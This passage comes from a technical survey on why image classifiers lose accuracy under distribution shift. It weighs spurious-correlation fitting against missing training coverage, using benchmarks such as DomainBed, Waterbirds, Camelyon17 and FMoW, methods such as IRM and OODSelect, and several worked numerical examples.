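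On ImageNetV2, by contrast, pre-training hardly helped on either part. No model had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on the full set, although the largest had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. But ImageNetV2 may simply contain harder pictures, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, so this result does not establish that the models had fit a bias. A failure of pre-training is evidence for bias-fitting only if nothing else explains the drop in accuracy.

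The split is also imperfect. It placed 81% of ImageNetV2 outside the support, although people can hardly distinguish those pictures from the rest. The network may have detected traces of the collection process that are unrelated to what the pictures show.

Pre-training may also have helped with sketches largely by supplying the kind of image that ImageNet lacked, rather than by enabling strong extrapolation. Web collections contain many sketches, and CLIP did much worse on renditions when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from its training data.

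### Two repairs on satellite images

If bias and missing coverage cause different errors, the two repairs should correct errors on different images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, whose training images date from 2002 to 2012 and test images from 2016 and 2017. Classifiers also tend to do worse in regions with few training images. The researchers used pre-training to help with the later years and last-layer retraining on region-balanced data to help with those regions.

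Pre-training and last-layer retraining each improved effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them improved it most. An image counted as corrected if, averaged over 64 runs, an unrepaired network usually got it wrong and a repaired one usually got it right. The two repairs corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

This is some of the most direct evidence that both causes can operate in one dataset, though it doesn't separate them completely. The last-layer retraining used a validation set from outside the training distribution, so it also exposed the classifier to some shifted images. A region with few training images also lacks coverage.

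In an artificial version with small CIFAR-10 photographs, 80% of the training images had a tint assigned to their class. Every test image had a random tint and a black border that did not appear in training. The sets of images that reweighting and pre-training corrected overlapped more here, probably because every test image posed both problems. Many images were still corrected by only one of the two methods.

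### Sixty-four edited portraits

In CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on CelebA, and it had very little effective robustness, as their account of pre-training predicts. They then made a training set of 64 images, made up of 32 portraits of women and a copy of each in which an image editor had changed blond hair to brown or black, or dark hair to blond. They kept only the changes within the hair region, so age, face and background were the same in both versions.

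Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited portraits were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more images. The pre-trained model also generalized better from women's hair to men's than the other networks did.

The experiment separates the two repairs unusually well. Editing removed the misleading correlations, but the training set became far smaller and contained no men. Pre-training made up for much of the lost coverage. A simpler, unedited set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues found editing more effective.

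The method needed more than the 64 images. The researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, and the image editor was itself a large pre-trained model. Hair color is also easy to edit in isolation, unlike, say, a tumor.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Other evidence suggests that pre-training can reduce the harm from spurious correlations. Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained language models generalize better from the few training examples that contradict a spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this finding, but they describe the benefit as better extrapolation from rare examples and argue that the underlying bias remains.

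Results from different image studies fit the view that pre-training helps when data is scarce but doesn't correct bias in the data. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% when Li and colleagues trained from scratch and 74.9% when Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. On CelebA the corresponding figures were 50.5% and 46.9%, so pre-training brought no visible benefit. Waterbirds has very few images of waterbirds on land, and a network that already recognizes birds can learn more from each one. CelebA has many more images of blond men than Waterbirds has of waterbirds on land, and pre-training doesn't make gender less predictive of hair color.

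The two studies tuned their networks differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was also higher with pre-training (98.1% versus 88.8%), and effective robustness would exclude the part of the gain that usually accompanies such an increase. But someone who wants to classify waterbirds on land benefits from the whole gain. The rule that pre-training does not repair bias is most reliable when there are many counterexamples and the correlation still makes the spurious feature useful.

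### Misleading features from pre-training

A model that isn't fine-tuned on a task's training set, such as CLIP when it classifies by captions alone, can avoid that set's biases. Combining it with a fine-tuned model can therefore improve robustness even where dataset bias is the main problem.

But pre-training data have biases of their own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. The fine-tuned network was still highly sensitive to tennis balls, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. If tennis balls became common in the test images, pre-training would make the classifier worse.

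Web-scale collections have the same problem, as CLIP's response to the carton watermark showed. Fine-tuning can make such a bias worse. Among models pre-trained on 3.6 billion images, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 8 points in one where only the last layer was fitted to ImageNet, and by 18 points in one where all the weights were fine-tuned.

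## What benchmark results say about which cause is common

Reweighting and pre-training help diagnose one dataset at a time. Benchmarks give broader evidence because they test many training methods or models on the same datasets. They do not measure what percentage of failures comes from fitting biased data, but some of their results would be surprising if that were the usual cause. For example, algorithms designed to ignore domain-specific features rarely beat ERM, and classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary test images are usually more accurate in new domains.

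### Invariant risk minimization

The best known of these algorithms is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which came from the same 2019 paper as Colored MNIST. It looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. One part of the network, Φ, turns an image into features, and a second part, w, turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in training domain e, IRM chooses Φ and w to

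minimize Σ_e R_e(w, Φ), such that w is the best possible choice for Φ in every domain e

Without the condition, this would be ERM with equally weighted domains. The condition excludes features for which the best prediction differs between domains. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only color should be 90% confident in one training domain and 80% confident in the other, so no single w is best in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both domains, so the same w is best in both.

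The exact condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, so the practical version uses a penalty. The network produces a score f, and w becomes a single number that multiplies it. If 1 is the best multiplier in a domain, the slope of the loss at w = 1 is zero there. Training then minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the logistic loss, a color rule with 85% confidence has a total loss of 0.845 over the two training domains, and its squared slopes add up to 0.015. A shape rule with 75% confidence has a higher loss, 1.125, but its slopes are zero. Shape therefore beats this color rule once λ is above about 19.

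IRM needs training domains in which the relationship between color and label differs. If color matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, neither rule would incur a penalty and IRM would choose color. IRM also learns nothing about feature values that are absent from every training domain, so it has no direct way to fix under-coverage.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark because earlier comparisons had used different datasets, network designs and ways of choosing the final model. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, and its published version covers fourteen algorithms. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed as well as the best specialized algorithms.

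Researchers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep one. If they keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, they favor any spurious feature that works there. On Colored MNIST, they would keep a version that relies on color. Choosing with labeled images from the test domain avoids this, but such images are supposed to be unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the current protocol may still leak information about the test data.

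ERM may also do well because of how these benchmarks are designed. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) point out that every class usually appears in every training domain. A rule that recognizes horses only in photographs would misclassify the painted horses in the training set, so ERM already favors features that the domains share.

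They illustrated this with digits on different backgrounds. In one domain, each digit had its own shade of gray as a background, and in another, its own texture. A network trained on either domain alone got about 15% of plain digits right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training on both raised this to 24%, presumably because neither shade nor texture predicted the digit in every image. In PACS, training on more visual styles also improved accuracy on a new style when the total number of training images stayed the same.

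Sivaprasad and colleagues then changed the PACS test to withhold one randomly chosen style for each class, rather than the same style for every class. The training set might lack sketches of horses and photographs of dogs, but it would include sketches and photographs of other classes. The networks performed worse on this version, even though they had trained on every style. The training data lacks some combinations of class and style, and it also contains misleading correlations, so a network can learn that sketches are never horses. The standard benchmarks leave out this kind of shift, so they may understate how often networks fit bias in less balanced collections.

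### Results grouped by type of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialized algorithms on two groups of datasets to see whether most such algorithms handle only one type of shift. The first group had mostly diversity shift and consisted of PACS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon17 and Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles). The second had mostly correlation shift and consisted of Colored MNIST, a modified version of CelebA, and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles).

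ERM averaged 70.5% on the diversity-shift group. The best algorithm, RSC, averaged 71.1%, and the other 14 did worse than ERM. RSC suppresses the features that currently influence the network most, to make it learn others. On the correlation-shift group, ERM averaged 63.1% and IRM 73.0%, but this difference comes entirely from Colored MNIST:

| Algorithm | Diversity-shift group | Colored MNIST | Average of CelebA and NICO |
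|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 79.7% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| VREx, which penalizes unequal losses across domains | 70.0% | 56.3% | 79.4% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 80.1% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations. Even IRM's result on Colored MNIST is optimistic, because they used images from the test domain to choose the models.

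These failures are much stronger evidence against the algorithms than against the bias-fitting explanation. In Colored MNIST, color is known to mislead the classifier, yet 12 of the 15 specialized algorithms scored below 35%, when a classifier can reach 75% using shape alone. If an algorithm fails where a bias certainly exists, its failure on another dataset is weak evidence that no bias exists there. Methods with more information can succeed. Kirichenko and colleagues nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on the standard CelebA dataset by retraining the last layer on a balanced set of images.

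The results for the diversity-shift group are consistent with under-coverage, since none of the algorithms added the missing kind of image. But the results would look the same if the classifiers had fit a bias that the algorithms could not remove.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms make a network's features similar across the training domains but not in new ones. The less similar the features were in a new domain, the more errors the network made. A method designed to remove bias can therefore fail because it has too few training domains, even if it works on those domains. Some algorithms did make features similar in all domains, but the features then became less useful for classifying images from the new one.

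### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that, across many models, those with higher accuracy in the training domain also tend to have higher accuracy in a new domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This seems to contradict the explanation that classifiers fail because they fit biased data. A classifier that relies more on a spurious feature should do better in the training domain and worse where the feature misleads, so accuracy in the new domain should fall as accuracy in the training domain rises.

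Whether it does depends on how much the correlation changes. Suppose three classifiers rely on an animal's setting to different degrees, with A relying on it least and C most:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on animals in their usual setting | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy on animals in an unusual setting | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Ordinary test, 90% usual settings | 78.0% | 86.0% | 92.2% |
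| New domain, 80% usual settings | 76.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| New domain, 10% usual settings | 62.0% | 54.0% | 45.8% |

In the domain with 80% usual settings, C is the best classifier and the line rises, while in the domain with 10%, C is the worst and the line falls. The slope changes sign when roughly half of the settings are usual. The spurious feature can do harm even when the line rises. In the 80% domain, C scores 5.8 percentage points lower than on the ordinary test, entirely because of the changed settings.

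The line can also rise when every classifier relies heavily on the setting. If better classifiers recognize animals more reliably in all settings, their accuracy improves in both domains, even though each still makes many more errors in unusual settings.

### Datasets where the relation reverses

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets on which classifiers with higher accuracy in the training domain tended to have lower accuracy in the new one. Their main example was Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained identically except for the random seed, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered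 it at the new hospital.

The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. This made the downward slope obvious. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell.

All the last layers for a given network were trained on the same features and the same images, so missing images alone do not explain this pattern well. The layers differed in how they weighted the features, and the weights that worked best at the training hospitals were not the best at the new one. Missing images may still explain why accuracy was lower overall at the new hospital.

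Earlier studies could easily miss such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks in one graph, the downward slopes disappeared. These classifiers had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital, so the points formed a nearly vertical band. Choosing models by ordinary accuracy similarly hides the pattern, because it discards the classifiers that have lower ordinary accuracy but do better elsewhere.

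Teney and colleagues also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of scientific texts, but they say it is difficult to estimate how often reversals happen. They looked for datasets and training methods that would reveal a trade-off, rather than drawing a random sample of real shifts.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious correlations?

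In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark is the wrong test for reliance on spurious features if accuracy in the test domain rises strongly with accuracy in the training domain. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and prove that this pattern, called accuracy on the line, disappears when those conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the spurious correlation reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In the example with three classifiers, the domain with 10% usual settings would meet this condition, but the one with 80% would not.

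Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of them show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs at a second hospital also have tubes, testing the classifier there would not expose the problem.

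Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritizing datasets that don't. In the final abstract, they also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations.

Anyone who defends the bias-fitting explanation this way must concede that, if most benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, bias-fitting cannot be the main reason classifiers lose accuracy on them. But a rising line does not rule out bias-fitting as the main reason, since classifier C lost accuracy purely because it relied on the setting. The line shows only that the benefits of higher ordinary accuracy outweigh any harm from greater reliance on spurious features, and that harm could still be considerable.

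### Subsets hidden by the average

A test set can also contain both kinds of image. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for images on which better models do worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then chose a fixed number of images to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on those images as negative as possible. They checked the result by recalculating the correlation for models not used in the selection.

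They counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. These are the largest subsets they found with one:

| Test set | Images in the subset | All test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC | 55,000 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects from four collections | 800 | 2,656 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 129,838 | 27% |
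| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 1,500 | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 250 | 3,929 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Accuracy on the remaining 23% of the images must therefore have risen enough with ordinary accuracy to outweigh the negative trend on the subset.

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just difficult ones. Selecting the images that differed most from the training images in CLIP's features also failed to find the reversed subsets, which is some evidence against under-coverage as the whole explanation. However, the images selected from Terra Incognita include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out look more like the training images. A classifier may rely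 on a misleading background most when the animal itself appears in an unfamiliar form.

The percentages do not estimate how many errors come from bias-fitting, because OODSelect searches for the most negative correlation it can find and the researchers did not test whether the pattern holds for newly collected images. A strong negative correlation can also occur when accuracy drops very little. For the X-rays, different labeling rules could also explain the pattern. If MIMIC's labels for some borderline images differ from those the training hospitals would give, a model that learned the original rule better would do worse on those images.

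Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of averaging, and in another version that it "often" is. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, but the differences between datasets are still informative. In PACS, where the test images are sketches, only a small subset shows the reversal, as expected if classifiers fail mainly because they never trained on sketches. The subsets are much larger in Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, which suggests that fitting biased data contributes there, even though Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.00 for all three datasets.

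### Texture preference as a predictor

If a preference for texture causes many failures, networks with a weaker preference should generalize better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this with 48 ImageNet models. All were ResNet-50 networks that differed in how researchers had trained them, so the network's design could not explain the differences. For each model, Gavrikov and Keuper measured three kinds of bias:

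- its preference for shape or texture when the two conflict;
- its reliance on coarse or fine detail;
- its critical band, the range of detail in which added noise most disrupts recognition.

They compared these measurements with accuracy on several kinds of test, including distorted images, sketches and images altered to fool the network. None of the biases predicted generalization well across all the tests.

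This result is a problem for the claim that texture preference is the main cause of failures on ImageNet. If it were, the models with the weakest preference should have had a clear advantage. The result is weaker evidence against bias-fitting in general, because a feature causes errors only where its relation to the label changes. Relying less on texture should help with line drawings but may not help with blurred photographs, where blur removes fine texture but also makes outlines less distinct, so a single score for texture preference can't predict accuracy on both.

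The measurements are also uncertain because researchers dispute what the standard texture test shows. If training that reduces one bias strengthens another, as may have happened with the carton watermark, comparing only texture preference would not show the increase in the other bias.

### Making use of domain-specific features

A final objection is that domain-specific features can be worth keeping. A half-hidden animal in a desert is more likely to be a camel than a cow, and a classifier that ignores the desert wastes this information. But the relation between setting and animal may be different in the next domain.

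Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, try to relearn that relation in each new domain without any labels. Their network separates an image into content, such as the animal's shape, and domain-specific features, such as the background. It uses the content to guess the labels of the new images, then uses the guesses to estimate how the background relates to the label there. Since the guesses contain errors, the method corrects for them:

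share of cows on a background = (share of guesses that are "cow" + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1)

Here h₁ is the share of cows that the content classifier correctly labels "cow", and h₀ is the share of camels that it correctly labels "camel". Suppose both are 0.8, and the classifier labels 26% of the animals on grass in the new domain "cow". The corrected share of cows is (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 10%. Grass is now evidence of a camel, which the classifier can use when an animal is hard to see. The correction works only if the content classifier's error rates are the same as in training, so the estimate will be wrong if shapes are harder to recognize in the new domain.

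The method averaged 83.4% on PACS, 72.0% on Office-Home and 44.8% on DomainNet, a larger collection of styles, while ERM averaged 78.0%, 67.6% and 40.9%. But the method, unlike ERM, adapted to unlabeled images from the test domain. Ye and colleagues got 81.5% on PACS with ERM and a network of the same design, so part of the 5.4-point gain on PACS may come from a weak baseline. The best competing method was 0.3 points behind on Office-Home and 0.2 behind on DomainNet.

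Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use style in a more indirect way. They train a separate classifier for each training domain and combine the classifiers' scores in a new one. The weight of the classifier from domain e is

w_e = exp(−d_e / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ)

where d_e measures how much the style of the new domain differs from that of domain e, and τ controls how strongly the method favors similar domains. The sum covers only the most similar training domains. Style therefore influences which classifiers count most, but no classifier uses it directly to predict a label.

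On the satellite images of FMoW, this method scored 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for both ERM and IRM. It scored 49.7% with equal weights for every classifier, so style contributed little. Style mattered much more on iWildCam, a camera-trap collection with 182 classes. ERM scored 42.3% there, IRM 34.6%, equal weights 44.4% and the full method 61.7%. The full method also used unlabeled images grouped by camera, which ERM and IRM did not.

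These results undermine the assumption that a good classifier must discard everything specific to a domain. They are compatible with the bias-fitting explanation, because the harm comes from applying an old relation where it no longer holds, and both methods avoid this by adjusting to the new domain. The gain on iWildCam may come mostly from common animals, since the full method scored 11.6 and ERM 11.2 on a measure that gives every species equal weight.

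## Diagnosing a particular failure

Benchmarks can't show why a particular classifier lost accuracy in a particular domain. If its engineers can retrain it, the cleanest test is to change the two suspected causes separately and keep everything else the same, including the number of training images.

### Four training sets of equal size

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs does badly on a test set of night photographs in which each animal is indoors half the time. The engineers build four training sets of 10,000 photographs, half cats and half dogs. Two sets contain only daytime photographs. In the other two, night photographs replace 2,000 of the daytime ones. One set of each pair has 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, while in the other the setting is unrelated to the animal. These accuracies on the night photographs are invented:

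| Training set | Setting predicts the animal | Setting does not predict the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 60% | 80% |
| Night photographs included | 63% | 86% |

Adding night photographs alone raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, and breaking the correlation alone raises it by 20, so bias-fitting is the larger problem. Both changes together raise accuracy by 26 points, 3 more than the sum of the separate gains. This excess is the interaction:

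86 − 80 − 63 + 60 = 3

Adding night photographs raises accuracy by 6 points when the setting no longer predicts the animal, but by only 3 when it does, perhaps because a network that relies mostly on the setting gains little from recognizing animals better in the dark. The interaction can also be negative. If each change alone raised accuracy to 75% and both together raised it to 78%, the interaction would be −12, and it would make no sense to credit most of the gain to one cause.

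Small interactions are hard to measure. With 1,000 test photographs, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.7 points if the four results vary independently, so the 3-point interaction in the example could be due to chance, but the 20-point gain could not. Accuracy also varies between training runs, so the engineers should train each version several times.

The added night photographs need to show animals in their usual setting as often as the original photographs do, which is 90% of the time. If animal and setting were unrelated in the night photographs, the overall share would fall to 82%, and the engineers would be reducing the bias in the data as well as adding the missing night photographs.

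Breaking the correlation has a similar side effect, because it raises the number of outdoor cats from 500 to 2,500. To check whether the extra cats explain the gain, the engineers could train on 500 photographs of each combination of animal and setting. This set has no more outdoor cats than the biased one, so if it still gives higher accuracy, the extra cats can't be the reason.

*CalibCause* (2026) tested a network that graded diabetic eye disease in a collection of images called EyePACS. Its agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect, was 0.746 when the training set included EyePACS images and 0.524 when it did not. But leaving out EyePACS also removed about two thirds of the training images. Without a comparison training set of the same reduced size, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar images and how much from having fewer training images.

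*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) describes a tool that can help build such training sets. It resamples an existing collection and separately controls the correlation, the class frequencies and the frequencies of a second attribute. Someone must first label that attribute in every image.

### Experiments that varied both shifts

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared spurious correlations, rare attribute values and values unseen in training, alone and in combination. They used training sets of closely matched size for two datasets, CelebA and one of simple drawn shapes. Spurious correlation lowered accuracy the most. Adding unseen values of another attribute lowered it very little further, so gaps in the training data mattered little while the correlation remained.

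The ranking depends on how strong each shift was. The correlation held in 99% of the training images. If each of three shapes has its own color in training and all combinations are equally common in the test, color predicts the wrong shape in two thirds of the test images. If instead one of three colors is missing from training, only a third of the test images have an unfamiliar color.

Jeon and colleagues also found that methods designed for one kind of shift tended to help with the others. If a method fixes a failure, that is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the method's name or purpose might suggest.

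Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, varied how strongly the color of an added square correlated with a picture's class. They made nine two-class tasks from ImageNet, with 2,400 training pictures each, and put a colored square near the edge of every training picture. The color matched the class in 52% to 80% of the pictures, where 50% would mean no correlation. To create a diversity shift, they tested on new kinds of object within each class. For example, a network might learn "flower" from orchids, poppies and roses, then have to classify sunflowers and tulips.

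The test pictures had squares paired with the classes as in training, squares paired differently, no squares, or squares in new colors. For each test, the researchers fitted a line to show how much the network's AUC changed as the training correlation grew stronger. These are the sizes of the slopes:

| Test objects | Same pairing | Different pairing | No squares | New colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
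| Familiar kinds | 1.17 | 1.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| New kinds | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A stronger training correlation between squares and objects raised performance when the pairing stayed the same at test time and lowered it when the pairing changed. This effect appeared even at correlations slightly above 50%. But when the test images had no squares, or had squares in new colors, performance hardly depended on the training correlation. The networks had learned to recognize the objects, but they still used familiar squares when they were present.

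The slopes were smaller for new kinds of object, by about 10% when the pairing changed. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that diversity shift can weaken reliance on a spurious feature. They had expected a network to rely more on the square when the object was unfamiliar. The invented night photographs follow the same pattern, since breaking the correlation gains 20 points without night photographs in training and 23 with them.

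But a smaller slope does not prove that the network used the square less. Unfamiliar objects may make its scores vary more from picture to picture, in which case the same effect of the square on the scores would change the ranking of fewer pictures. Bissoto and colleagues also changed the objects in the test rather than adding the missing kinds to the training set, so their experiment doesn't measure how much adding them would have helped.

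### Dividing a drop without retraining

Engineers who can't retrain a classifier can still analyze its errors on labeled images from both domains. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in error into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

P is the training domain and Q the test domain. Let x be some description of an image, such as its background. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the classifier's error rates on images with that description in each domain, and E averages them over a distribution of x. S is an artificial distribution that gives the most weight to values common in both domains:

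s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The first part of the sum measures the effect of changed frequencies among familiar inputs, the second a changed relation between input and label, and the third poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Here is an invented example with cows and camels:

| Background | Share in training | Share in test | Share in S | Error in training domain | Error in test domain |
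|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 14% |
| Sand | 25% | 25% | 40% | 14% | 24% |
| Snow | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 41% |

The average error is 6.5% in the training domain and 30% in the test domain. If the backgrounds had the same shares as in S, the average error would be 8% with the training domain's error rates and 18% with the test domain's. Of the 23.5-point increase, 1.5 points therefore come from changed background frequencies, 10 from a changed relation, and 12 from unfamiliar backgrounds.

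For images without such a list of backgrounds, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. If both domains supply the same number of images, each training-domain image is weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the test domain, and each test-domain image in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the training domain. Images that clearly belong to one domain therefore get very little weight in S.

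The three parts don't correspond neatly to bias-fitting and under-coverage. Suppose a pet classifier correctly classifies 98% of animals in their usual setting and 60% of those in an unusual one, and the share in the usual setting falls from 90% to 10%. Its error rises from 5.8% to 36.2%. If x is the setting alone, and indoor and outdoor pictures are equally common in both domains, the formula assigns all 30.4 points to a changed relation. If x covers both the animal and the setting, the relation has not changed, because an outdoor cat is labeled a cat in both domains, and the formula assigns 15.2 points to changed frequencies and 15.2 to rare inputs. A clear case of bias-fitting can therefore look like a shortage of certain images, depending on how much of the image x describes.

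Cai and colleagues first checked the method on census records, where they knew the cause. When a program learned to predict employment only from people aged 25 or younger, the method attributed 17.2 points of its drop on the general population to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to the other parts. They then used it on the satellite images of FMoW, with each network's own features as x. One network used ERM. The other used DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that look alike in both domains:

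| Part of the drop in accuracy | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Changed frequencies | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed relation | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Rare or unfamiliar inputs | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

DANN made the features more alike across domains, as intended, but the total drop stayed at about 7 points because the relation between features and labels now differed between domains. The result depends on the classifier as well as the dataset, so the ERM column alone does not show that this relation is unchanged in FMoW.

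The method needs some overlap between the domains. If every test image is unlike every training image, there are no shared inputs for comparing the error rates. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined when the supports don't match, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, can divide a drop among more than these three parts. They begin with a causal diagram of how the images and labels arise, which gives a list of n mechanisms that could have changed, such as how color depends on the label. The share of the drop for mechanism d is its Shapley value, an average over every order in which the mechanisms could change:

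share of d = (1/n) Σ_C [V(C and d) − V(C)] / (n − 1 choose |C|)

C runs over all sets of the other mechanisms, including the empty set, and |C| is the number of mechanisms in C. V(C) is the change in performance if only the mechanisms in C change. With two mechanisms, the share of each is the average of its effect alone and its effect after the other has changed. In the night-photograph example, coverage gets 4.5 points, the average of 3 and 6, and the broken correlation gets 21.5. Averaging splits the interaction equally by convention, so the equal split is not evidence about the cause.

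Zhang and colleagues estimate V by reweighting images from the training domain instead of retraining the classifier. The method requires knowing the causal diagram and observing every variable in it. Anything that occurs in the test domain must also be possible in the training domain, so the method is unsuited to a completely new visual style.

One experiment on Colored MNIST changed how often color matched the label. The method correctly attributed the whole drop in performance to that change for a classifier trained by ERM, but attributed almost nothing to the change for one trained with Group DRO, which did not rely on color. Estimates of diversity and correlation shift can't distinguish these cases because they describe the images, not a particular classifier.

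On Camelyon17, the method attributed most of the drop in performance between hospitals to a changed distribution of images and little to a changed relation between image and label. This result is consistent with under-coverage, but also with reliance on stain color. As in the pet example, a classifier that has learned a bias can make more mistakes even when the relation between the whole image and its label stays the same.

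### Poor features or a poor last layer

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* divides a classifier's error according to where in the network the problem lies. The method measures four error rates, and for two of them it fits a new last layer to the network's frozen features. This invented example compares two classifiers with the same error in a new domain:

| Error rate | Classifier A | Classifier B |
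|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, in the training domains | 2% | 2% |
| Last layer fitted to the new domain, tested there | 4% | 24% |
| Last layer fitted to all domains, tested in the new one | 7% | 27% |
| Original classifier, in the new domain | 30% | 30% |

If e₀′ to e₃′ are the four rates from top to bottom, the error in the new domain is

e₃′ = e₀′ + (e₁′ − e₀′) + (e₂′ − e₁′) + (e₃′ − e₂′)

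The first term is the failure to fit the training domains. The second is inseparability, where the features don't distinguish the classes in the new domain. The third is misalignment, where each domain would need a different last layer. The fourth is the additional error from learning one last layer when another would have worked better across all domains.

Most of classifier A's error, 23 points, comes from the last layer. This suggests bias-fitting, since the features contained the information the classifier needed but the last layer weighted them badly. For classifier B, 22 points of error come from features that don't separate the classes, which suggests under-coverage. But a perfect correlation can also leave poor features, and the fit uses labeled images that the original classifier never had. Both limitations also apply to last-layer retraining.

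On a version of Colored MNIST, the features separated the classes within every domain, and nearly all the error came from misalignment or the last layer. On Camelyon17, inseparability was always present and was the largest source of error for the classifiers that did well.

The researchers then replaced the trained features with frozen ones from a network pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. When they fitted only the last layer with ERM, the error at the test hospital was 7.0% to 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch on the tissue images. The general features were evidently better for the new hospital than those learned from the three training hospitals. This could be because pre-training covered more kinds of image, or because features learned without tumor labels could not fit a link between stain and tumor. The two networks also had different designs, which could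 have contributed to the gap.

### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | If the classifier fits a bias | If coverage is missing | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
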